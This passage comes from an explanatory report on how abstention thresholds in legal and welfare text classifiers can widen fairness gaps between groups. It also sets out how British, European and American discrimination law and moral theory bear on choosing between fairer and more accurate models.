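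Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained an encoder to separate simple from complex sentences in several languages. When it abstained on the least certain 10% of sentences, macro-F1 rose from 81 to 85. But the usual confidence score became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, which is a concern for claimants who write differently from the people in the training data.

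Developers can improve the confidence score. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing so on human rights cases. One method runs the model many times on the same case, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how far the answers agree. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single score did, but it takes much more computing. Another method penalizes the model during training whenever it is more confident about a case it handled badly than about one it handled well. This helped without reducing accuracy, though it helped less for Convention articles that states are rarely found to violate.

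### Equal accuracy, unequal protection

Santosh and Chowdhury illustrate the fairness problem with eight men and eight women. The model is right about six people in each group, so its accuracy is 75% for both. The confidence figures here are invented:

| Group | Confidence of the six right answers | Confidence of the two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.58 |
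| Women | 0.96, 0.92, 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.57 | 0.95, 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.75, two men's cases and two women's cases go to a person, so coverage is 75% in both groups. The men's cases contain the model's only two errors about men, and a careful reviewer corrects both. The model had already classified the two women's cases correctly, so its two errors about women go uncorrected. Selective risk is zero for men and 33% for women.

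Abstention lowers overall selective risk from 25% to 17%. An office that looked only at this figure, or only at accuracy and coverage by group, would think review was working well for everyone.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this kind of problem in real data. They tested models trained in the standard way on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, including one of 448,000 online comments that a model classified as toxic or not. They chose datasets in which models were known to rely on misleading cues, such as whether a comment mentions Christianity, and looked at groups for which the cue suggested the wrong label.

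Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the worst-served group often gained little or nothing. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the most confident half of the outputs raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On the comments, accuracy for the worst-served group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On photographs of celebrities it fell steadily, because the model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

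To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. (They measure confidence from zero, for a toss-up.) Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. If most of a group's margins are well above zero, the cases left are nearly all right. If most are below zero, the cases left are mostly wrong. The table works this out for three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves of the same width:

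| | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on cases kept | Share sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| Group 2 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| Group 3 | 40% | 32% | 67% |

Group 2 gains from abstention but falls further behind group 1, and group 3 does worse than before. Jones and colleagues proved that when margins follow a bell curve, or any of many similar symmetric distributions, abstaining more always raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and always lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%. Real margins are often lopsided, which may be why accuracy both rose and fell in some of their results.

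The experiments also included group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups a model handles worst. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and accuracy for the worst-served group then rose consistently as the model abstained more. This suggests that an office should deal with a gap in accuracy before it adds a review threshold. But the datasets had strong, known cues that misled the model, and court data may not have such cues.

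### Reliability in court data

Santosh and Chowdhury tested reliability by group on the four FairLex collections. Their more useful measure is refinement, which Gu and Hopkins (2023) introduced in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the wrong one has the higher confidence:

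$$\text{refinement}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the wrong answer is more confident}}{\text{right answers}\times\text{wrong answers}}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores about 50. In the example above, the ranking for men scores 0. The ranking for women scores 75, because the wrong answer has the higher confidence in nine of the 12 pairs.

Further pretraining on documents from the same courts, before fine-tuning, improved refinement for 34 of the 37 groups. For female applicants to the human rights court, it fell from 18.2 to 12.5, where lower is better. Santosh and Chowdhury write that underrepresented groups benefited most, but the three exceptions were all small groups: the youngest applicants, the oldest applicants, and facilities in the US Supreme Court data.

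However, pretraining on more text from the target court doesn't always help. In the 2024 study, Santosh and colleagues found that a model pretrained on Indian and US law, with no human rights cases, ranked its answers better than models of the same size whose pretraining included such cases. They suspect that those models learned misleading patterns from the court's documents. A model with only general pretraining did worst.

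Santosh and Chowdhury's main warning is that methods for reducing gaps in accuracy frequently widen gaps in reliability. They compared six methods with standard training on ten attributes, for a total of 60 comparisons. The gap in refinement between groups widened in 32 of them, about half. The most consistent effect was that average refinement got worse, which happened in 49 comparisons and made confidence a poorer guide overall.

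Group DRO narrowed the gap in refinement on seven of the ten attributes but worsened the average on eight. This looks more like levelling down than the improvement that Jones and colleagues found, although many of the changes are small and may be due to chance. Still, an office that retrains its model to close an accuracy gap should assume that its old review threshold no longer works and test it again.

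### Do larger groups get more overconfident predictions?

Santosh and Chowdhury also report that well-represented groups often receive overconfident predictions. This would be a surprising reversal of the usual worry about minorities. The evidence is their second measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is lower for a more reliable model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how the curve works for $N$ cases. Rank them by confidence, and let $R_i$ be the selective risk when the model keeps only the top $i$. The area is then the average:

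$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i$$

Since each $R_i$ is a share of errors, the area can't exceed 1. The published values run from 1.33 to 2,459.77.

One possible explanation appears in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.risk_cov_curve*, part of a software package for measuring uncertainty. With one setting, the code skips the division by $i$ and averages a running count of errors instead of an error rate. That count grows with the number of cases. If the example had 800 men instead of eight, with the same pattern of confidence, their score would rise from 0.4 to 25, while the eight badly protected women would score 1.5.

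Santosh and Chowdhury don't say how they scaled the area, and they may have used other code, but their figures look like counts. For the same models tested on the same 12,000 Chinese cases, the average area is 1,019 when the cases are divided into two genders and 304 when they are divided into seven regions. The totals across groups are close, at 2,038 and 2,125. Counts per group fall when the same cases are divided into more groups, but an average error rate shouldn't fall by two-thirds for that reason.

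The gender figures fit this explanation too. The area is 12.5 times as large for male defendants as for female defendants, and the training data contain 12.2 times as many men as women. Refinement is nearly the same for both, at 31.4 for men and 30.0 for women.

The largest group had the worst area on eight of the ten attributes, but the worst refinement on only three and the best on five. The paper also reports that gaps between groups widened. Measured by area, they widened in 53 of the 60 comparisons, but a count-based gap can grow simply because a method makes more errors in every group.

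The claim about larger groups therefore has little support, but it could still be true because refinement compares answers only within a group. A model might rank men's cases perfectly and still give all of them higher scores than women's, so that more errors about men pass a common threshold. An office can check this by counting what share of each group's errors lies above the threshold it plans to use. In the example, none of the men's errors and all of the women's lie above it.

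### What a reviewer adds

Let $C_g$ be coverage for group $g$, $R_g$ its selective risk, and $q_g$ the reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive. The group's final error rate is

$$E_g=C_gR_g+(1-C_g)\,q_g$$

Calculations like the one for the eight men assume that reviewers make no mistakes ($q_g = 0$). Suppose instead that they get a quarter of their cases wrong. The final error rate is then about 6% for men and 31% for women, compared with 25% for both without review. Review makes things worse for women because the reviewers see only cases that the model classified correctly, and they get some of those wrong.

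Reviewers may also be influenced by the output they are supposed to check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert. If so, the pattern might return as memory of the scandal fades.

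In real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk score based on the defendant's age and record. They report in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) that the score had little effect on decisions overall or on racial differences. They found signs that it widened an existing gap between men and women by making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

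Kentucky made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This is weaker evidence about causes than a randomized trial would give, since judges may have seen relevant facts that were missing from the data. But it shows how two people with the same recommendation can still get different results.

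These studies give little reason to expect reviewers to correct, on their own, a model's errors that differ between groups. But the studies tested how people respond to scores and advice, not how they review a queue of texts on which a classifier abstained. Reviewers of such a queue might be more careful because they know the model had low confidence, or they might tire of reading only hard cases.

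An office can measure $q_g$ by giving some files to two reviewers, one of whom doesn't see the model's answer. It should also have people check a random sample of the confident outputs in each group, because reviewers who only see low-confidence outputs never see the errors that matter most in the women's case. If about 5% of the confident outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 estimates that rate to within about three percentage points.

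### The cost of waiting

People whose cases go to review wait longer. In the bell-curve example, the model sends 48% of group 1's cases to a person and 67% of group 2's. If each review adds 20 days, group 1 waits about 10 extra days on average and group 2 about 13. Despite the longer wait, group 2 still has more errors among the cases the model decides. Jones and colleagues left both the downsides of abstaining and differences in coverage for later work.

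The share of cases sent for review can differ by kind of case as well as by group. Pugnana and Ruggieri found that common abstention methods tend to withhold a prediction more often for the rarer category. In a benefits office, that category might be urgent messages. If the tool sent most of them for review, people who have no food would have to wait, unless staff read the review queue first.

The harm from a delay also depends on whether the claimant is paid in the meantime. Someone whose payments continue while an official checks a fraud flag may lose nothing by waiting, but someone with a new claim who is paid nothing until the check is finished can get a correct decision after the rent was due. The office could make provisional payments on claims that the model would probably approve, or assign more reviewers to the groups that wait longest. It could also lower the threshold for those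 groups, but that would let through more of the model's errors about them and would treat equally uncertain cases differently because of who brought them.

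## Staying within the law when choosing a trade-off

Treating equally uncertain cases differently because of who brought them is a legal risk as well as a question of fairness. So is keeping a tool that applies one rule to everybody but harms one group more. An office that changes its model to reduce that harm can end up treating equally uncertain cases differently by group, and how far the law allows this depends on the country.

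### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. The closest American term is disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, which Americans call disparate impact, means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and its user can't justify it. A benefits office discriminates directly if it investigates a claimant because she is Roma. If its fraud filter isn't given anyone's ethnicity but flags phrases that Roma claimants use more often, any discrimination would be indirect.

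In Britain, an office can defend an indirect disadvantage by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as stopping fraud. Direct discrimination generally has no such defense, except when it is based on age. An office that uses each claimant's race to close an indirect gap may therefore replace a disadvantage it could have justified with direct discrimination, which it can't justify.

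The US Supreme Court faced this conflict in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. The results would have left no Black candidate eligible for the vacant posts, so the city, fearing a disparate-impact suit, threw them out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The Court ruled five to four that discarding the results because of the race of those who did well was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The gap in results wasn't enough without evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

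### Which fixes are lawful

Better training data is the safest fix. If a benefits office collects more messages from second-language writers, the same model and threshold still apply to every claimant. In Ricci, the Court said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Balancing the data by race, for example by repeating cases from a smaller group, is slightly riskier because developers use race to pick the cases. But the tool still doesn't use a claimant's race to sort their claim.

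Group-aware training, such as group DRO, uses group membership to set the model's parameters, but the finished model doesn't use it. American courts have not settled whether this treats anyone differently because of race. A claimant whose result got worse could argue that developers chose the new parameters for their effect on racial groups. The law professor Pauline Kim replies, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), that using race to remove bias from a model isn't automatically disparate treatment, since everyone faces the same model and nobody had a right to the old one. Her argument seems stronger if the office compares models on past cases before using any of them. It is weaker if the office scores this month's claimants, dislikes the racial mix of the results and rescores the same claimants with another model, because that resembles what New Haven did.

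Setting different thresholds by race is the riskiest fix, because race alone can then decide which of two claimants with the same fraud score is investigated. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, point out that many methods change people's results according to group membership, which UK law forbids except in special cases. In 1991, the US Congress banned the use of different cutoff scores by race, sex, religion or national origin on employment tests. Outside employment, a US public body that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that no method relying less on race would work.

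The rules for sex are somewhat looser. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores that took a defendant's sex into account, reasoning that this made the scores more accurate. Loomis had objected on due process grounds, so the court didn't decide whether using sex this way violated equal protection.

A group threshold is also easier to defend when it's used to give people help. Suppose the benefits office lowers the threshold for flagging urgent messages from second-language writers. Language isn't a protected characteristic in Britain's Equality Act, and the Act allows proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic. But if staff can't read every flagged message promptly, a first-language writer with no food could complain that the lower threshold moved her message down the queue.

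### The European human rights test

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. It lists language as a ground, along with sex, race and national origin, so it suits a complaint about a text classifier better than many equality laws do. The applicant must first connect the complaint to another Convention right. For a court tool that might be the right to a fair trial, and for welfare benefits it is often the protection of property. The state must then show that it had a legitimate aim and that the difference in treatment was reasonably proportionate to that aim.

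The leading case on indirect discrimination, D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic (2007), also concerned a sorting tool. Schools in Ostrava used psychological tests to place children in special schools with a simpler curriculum. According to the applicants' figures, these schools took 50.3% of Roma pupils and 1.8% of other pupils. The human rights court didn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. It accepted that the figures might not be fully reliable, but considered the trend clear enough to require the state to justify the disparity. The state failed to, partly because the tests had been designed for the majority population and might be biased against Roma children. A classifier trained mostly on the majority's texts could face the same objection.

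Under the same judgment, states may treat groups differently to correct factual inequalities, and failing to do so can itself violate Article 14. But nothing can justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. An office would therefore find it much easier to defend extra interpreters or better training data than a separate fraud threshold for Roma claimants.

EU law has its own ban on indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive covers social security, so it would apply to most benefits tools. It doesn't cover criminal trials, and it excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. An asylum tool that works worse for Eritreans could breach the directive only if the difference came from ethnic origin rather than citizenship.

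### What the EU's AI Act adds

These laws mostly give people a claim after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires work in advance on systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the relevant systems. The table applies this list to some legal text tools, using the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* for the court examples and its *Law Enforcement* page for the policing one.

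| Tool | Entry in the list | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing an asylum claim or the reliability of its evidence | Migration, 7(c) | Yes |
| Judging whether someone qualifies for a public benefit | Public services, 5(a) | Yes |
| Reading victim statements and police reports to assess the risk of domestic violence | Policing, 6(a) | Yes |
| Drafting a judgment from a case file | Courts, 8(a) | Yes |
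| Sorting new claims by area of law | Courts, 8(a) | No, under an exception |
| Sorting new claims and recommending which are admissible | Courts, 8(a) | Yes |
| Removing posts that break a platform's rules | None | No |

The exception covers tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It never applies to a tool that profiles individuals, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Some common uses remain hard to place, even after the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. For example, the Commission says the entry on benefits doesn't cover a tool that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided nobody uses its output to set priorities. A tool that flags urgent messages from claimants sets priorities, so its owner couldn't safely rely on that example.

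The Act places most obligations on the provider, which is usually the developer. A public office that builds its own tool is both the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system). *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. For a classifier trained on past decisions, meeting these requirements should include checking whether those decisions are suitable labels.

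The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the provider to record in its technical file any trade-offs made to comply with the Act, the system's accuracy for specific groups and the measures used to test for discriminatory effects. Test reports must be dated and signed. The Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for deployers to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. That qualification could leave buyers without the figures they need most, so they should ask for them in the contract.

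None of these provisions specifies a fairness measure or sets a maximum gap between groups. Providers also don't have to choose the most accurate model. The final Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which allows a slightly less accurate model if the provider can explain the choice. Waller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Act made maximizing accuracy crucial in high-impact uses, but it was still a proposal then.

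Testing for bias by ethnicity or religion requires data that EU privacy law strictly protects. A new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article replaces a provision that covered only these providers. It extends the permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to test.

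The National Law Review reports that European data protection authorities recommended keeping the condition of strict necessity, and the final text does keep it. Separate thresholds by ethnicity would fit poorly with this exceptional permission, which ends in deletion, because the office would need every claimant's ethnicity for as long as it used the tool. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat a test. Comparisons by sex, age or legal representation don't normally involve this specially protected data, so they need only comply with ordinary privacy rules. The same is usually true of comparisons by language, though language can sometimes reveal ethnic origin.

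The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also moved the start of the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An asylum agency that installs a biased tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before these duties apply, though discrimination law would apply from the first day. The permission to use sensitive data for bias testing is already in force. Proposed changes to the EU's general privacy law were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

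### The American retreat from disparate impact

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection offers little help against an unintended gap between groups. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racial difference in results violates the guarantee only if there was a discriminatory purpose. Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979) made clear that knowing about the difference isn't enough. The government must have acted because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it. Under this test, a state agency could keep a tool that it knows flags honest Black claimants more often than other honest claimants, as long as it doesn't keep the tool for that reason.

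Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programs that receive federal money, including many state courts and benefits offices. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination by race, color or national origin, but federal agencies wrote regulations under it that also prohibited unjustified disparate impact. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driver's license exam, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. Since then, Title VI's protection against disparate impact has depended on whether federal agencies choose to enforce it.

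In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact enforcement and to begin repealing the Title VI regulations. The Justice Department removed the relevant parts of its regulations that December. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July. The Education Department will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

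Enforcement agencies have also lost staff. *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026), a report for Human Rights Watch, found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys. Staffing at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, was the lowest in more than 40 years. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

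An executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits unjustified disparate impact in employment, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does the same in housing. Workers and tenants can sue under these laws without waiting for an agency. Neither law covers a criminal court or an asylum office. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to state courts and benefits offices. It requires them to make reasonable changes for disabled people, who can also sue.

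State law fills part of the gap. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 prohibits state and local governments in Illinois from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, color, national origin or gender, and it lets the people affected sue. California has a similar rule for programs that the state runs or funds. But states can't regulate federal agencies in this way. If the federal text-matching tool wrongly flagged an asylum applicant, the applicant would have to rely mainly on the Constitution, which requires proof that the discrimination was intentional, or on a claim that the agency acted unreasonably.

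### The duty to check

All these claims require evidence of how a tool treats each group, which the affected person rarely has. Two courts have dealt with this problem by asking what the public body had done to find out.

In Ewert v. Canada (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to estimate his risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known of concerns about them for years but hadn't established whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled, seven to two, that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools gave wrong results. If the service wanted to keep using them,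 it had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. But the Court rejected his constitutional claims of unequal treatment because there was no evidence that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

Bridges v. South Wales Police (2020) concerned cameras that compared the faces of passersby in Cardiff with a police watchlist. The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though it did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the force couldn't hand its own duty to a supplier. It also held that having an officer check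 each match before acting was not enough to meet the duty.

Neither case involved text, but the equality duty applies to what a public body does, whatever kind of data it uses. The Department for Work and Pensions therefore has to consider possible bias in a tool that reads claimants' messages, just as a police force does with cameras. The duty doesn't cover judges exercising judicial functions, so a judge's use of a prediction tool may fall outside it. Ewert is harder to apply elsewhere because it depended on a particular Canadian statute. Its reasoning would still apply to any law that requires officials to use accurate information about a person, since a score can't be called accurate for a group on which nobody has tested it.

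These rulings require a British office to make its own inquiries rather than simply trust the vendor's figures, but they don't require equal results. A police force that tested its software, found a gap and considered it carefully might satisfy the equality duty and still lose a discrimination case. The rulings go further than the AI Act in one respect, because Article 4a permits deployers to test for bias but doesn't require them to.

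### A fairer model that is two points less accurate

Suppose a benefits office is choosing between two fraud filters. Of 10,000 past claims, 2,000 came from an ethnic minority, and a fifth of the claims in each group were fraudulent. (The figures are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Honest majority claimants flagged, of 6,400 | 320 (5%) | 320 (5%) |
| Honest minority claimants flagged, of 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 120 (7.5%) |
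| Fraudulent claims missed, of 2,000 | 360 | 760 |

Model B would spare 200 honest people an investigation and miss 400 more fraudulent claims. If the office picks model A, an honest minority claimant who was flagged could challenge it. What each side has to show varies widely:

| Law | What the claimant must show | What the office must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Equality Act | The filter puts her ethnic group, including her, at a particular disadvantage | Using it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim |
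| European Convention, Article 14 | The filter has a clearly unequal effect on the enjoyment of a Convention right | There is an objective and reasonable justification |
| US Constitution and Title VI | The office chose model A because it harms the minority | Almost nothing, unless the claimant proves that purpose |
| Illinois Civil Rights Act | The filter has a discriminatory effect | Probably that it has a good reason to use the filter |

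In Britain, the difference between 20% and 5% would probably be enough to make the office justify its choice. Stopping fraud is a legitimate aim, and the filter helps achieve it. The judge would then ask whether a less harmful measure was available that wouldn't unacceptably compromise the aim, and whether the benefits of model A outweighed the harm. Model B might be such a measure, and the office would have to explain why missing 400 more fraudulent claims would be unacceptable. The office could also keep model A but continue payments until a person has checked the flag. If that costs little, the office would struggle to justify suspending payments as soon as model A flags a claim, even if it had good reasons to reject model B. Its defense would also be weak if it had never checked the labels that make model A look two points more accurate.

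An American employer choosing between two screening tools with a similar trade-off would face a different test under Title VII. A rejected applicant would first have to show the disparate impact, and the employer would then have to prove that its tool was related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant could win by showing that the employer had refused a less discriminatory alternative that served its needs. It is unclear whether a tool that is two points less accurate would qualify as such an alternative. A 1989 Supreme Court decision required alternatives to be equally effective. In 1991, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision, but the majority in Ricci still referred to an "equally valid" alternative.

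Applicants rarely have the data or the model they would need to find a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should therefore have to search for one themselves. Companies may be able to narrow the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, because equally accurate models can have different gaps. The strongest objection to requiring a "reasonable search" is that it has no obvious end point, because a developer can always train another model.

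A claimant could also challenge the choice of model B. If developers built it with better data, a majority claimant would have little to complain about, since her group's false-positive rate is the same under both models. If model B is model A with a higher threshold for the minority, she could point to a minority claimant with the same score whom the office left alone. In the United States, the office would then need a compelling reason for using race, such as strong evidence that it was correcting its own past discrimination, and in Britain it would probably lose.

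Comparing the models creates a record that can help either side. A claimant could use it to prove that the office knew of a fairer option, so a cautious lawyer might advise against drawing a frontier at all. That advice would be dangerous for a British public body after Bridges, and from December 2027 a provider will find it hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirements. It is more tempting for an American state agency, because a claimant who must prove discriminatory purpose gains much more from the agency's internal documents than from the gap itself. In the European Union, bodies that enforce equality law will be able to request the AI Act documents they need through the regulator, so a claimant may get help from a body with access to the provider's file.

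## Justifying the choice to the people it affects

A claimant who obtains an office's comparison of models may ask why the office chose one that got her case wrong. She may belong to a group for which the chosen model still works less well. Or she may be someone who would have won under a more accurate model, which the office rejected to reduce the gap in errors between groups.

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), a study of public attitudes, includes three hypothetical algorithms that raise both complaints. Suppose a benefits office could use any of them to decide claims, and that 1,000 women and 1,000 men have valid claims. (The approval rates are the study's accuracy figures, and the office is imaginary.)

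| | Women's valid claims approved | Men's valid claims approved | Women wrongly rejected | Men wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 89% | 99% | 110 | 10 |
| Balanced tool | 90% | 92% | 100 | 80 |
| Equal tool | 86% | 86% | 140 | 140 |

Switching from the accurate tool to the balanced one helps women, the worst-served group, at men's expense. Switching to the equal tool makes both groups worse off, which is called leveling down. If the office picks the balanced tool, the tool will wrongly reject Anna and 99 other women. It will also reject Mark, one of at least 70 men whose valid claims the accurate tool would have approved.

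### Adding up the errors

The office could tell Mark that it picked the tool that does the least harm overall. On a plain count that would be false, because the accurate tool makes 60 fewer errors. But errors may differ in cost. Let a wrongful rejection cost $w$ for a woman and $m$ for a man. The balanced tool does less harm only if

$$100w+80m<110w+10m$$

which means that $w$ must be more than seven times $m$. Unequal appeals could produce a difference of that size. If men got 90% of wrongful rejections overturned and women only 30%, either tool would leave 78 people without money they were owed. But then fixing appeals would help more people than changing the tool. If women's appeals succeeded as often as men's, the accurate tool would leave only 12 people unpaid.

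No positive weights can favor the equal tool, because it makes more errors than either alternative against both women and men.

This sum leaves out any value that fairness has in itself. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between the two must be a weighted sum of the value someone places on each. In its simplest form, with accuracy and the gap in percentage points, that might be

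$$\text{score}=\text{average accuracy}-\lambda\times\text{gap}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of points of accuracy that the office would give up to narrow the gap by one point. The balanced tool ranks above the accurate one if $\lambda$ is above 0.375. If $\lambda$ is above 2.5, the equal tool ranks first, even though it is the worst of the three for both women and men. An office that wants to give fairness a numerical weight would do better to apply it to the results of the worst-served group than to the gap.

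Harsanyi's theorem assumes that preferences between risky options follow the standard rules of expected utility. Some philosophers and economists reject those rules where fairness is at stake. If two people equally need something that only one can have, a coin toss seems fairer than handing it to one of them, even though one person gets it either way.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimizing weighted errors while keeping the difference in false-negative rates within a small tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of two points would select the balanced tool, while a tolerance of zero would select the equal tool because it is the only one without a gap. The method also requires an office to state how much weight it gives each kind of error, so claimants can dispute the weights.

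### Comparing complaints one at a time

Mark may feel that adding up errors treats his loss as acceptable because other people gain. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory, contractualism, that addresses this worry. Contractualists judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and they compare individual complaints without adding them together.

After the decisions are made, the complaints are about equally strong. Mark loses money he was entitled to, and so does any woman the accurate tool wrongly rejects. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break such a tie, which favors the accurate tool because it makes fewer errors.

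Before the decisions, nobody knows whose claim the tool will get wrong, so people can complain only about risk. The balanced tool raises a man's risk of wrongful rejection from 1% to 8% and lowers a woman's from 11% to 10%. Men have the stronger complaint if what matters is how much a person loses, and women do if what matters is who faces the highest risk. Contractualists can count both, but a one-point gain seems too small to outweigh a seven-point loss when it leaves women's risk nearly as high as before. Everyone could reasonably reject the equal tool, because either alternative gives both men and women a lower risk.

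These averages can hide a much stronger complaint, because a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same text. If Anna writes in a style that the tool handles badly, she may be almost certain to lose, while most other women face hardly any risk. Telling her that her risk was 10% would be misleading. To find the strongest complaint against its tool, an office has to look for people like Anna within each group.

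### Putting the worst-served group first

The office might instead say that it gives priority to whichever group the tool serves worst. A strict version of this rule selects the balanced tool and would allow any loss to men until they became the worst-served group. A milder version gives extra weight to people who are worse off, but it would select the balanced tool only if it counted a woman's wrongful rejection as more than seven times as bad as a man's. Both versions count against the equal tool because it makes women's results worse.

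The argument for priority is usually about people whose lives are going badly, and a high error rate is only weak evidence of that. Anna might have savings while Mark has none. Priority makes more sense if people in the worst-served group are poor or have no lawyer, since they are also less able to recover from an error.

An office may be able to avoid this conflict. In Chalkidis and colleagues' tests on Swiss appeals grouped by language, group-robust training improved results for the worst-served group and barely worsened them for the others. Each of these arguments supports such a fix, so an office should look for one before asking Mark to bear a loss.

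### Equal concern and one's own case

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment, which means giving everyone the same share of something, from treatment as an equal, which means showing everyone the same concern and respect. A state can meet its duty of equal concern without giving every group the same error rate, but it fails in that duty if it tolerates errors against women that it would have fixed at once for men.

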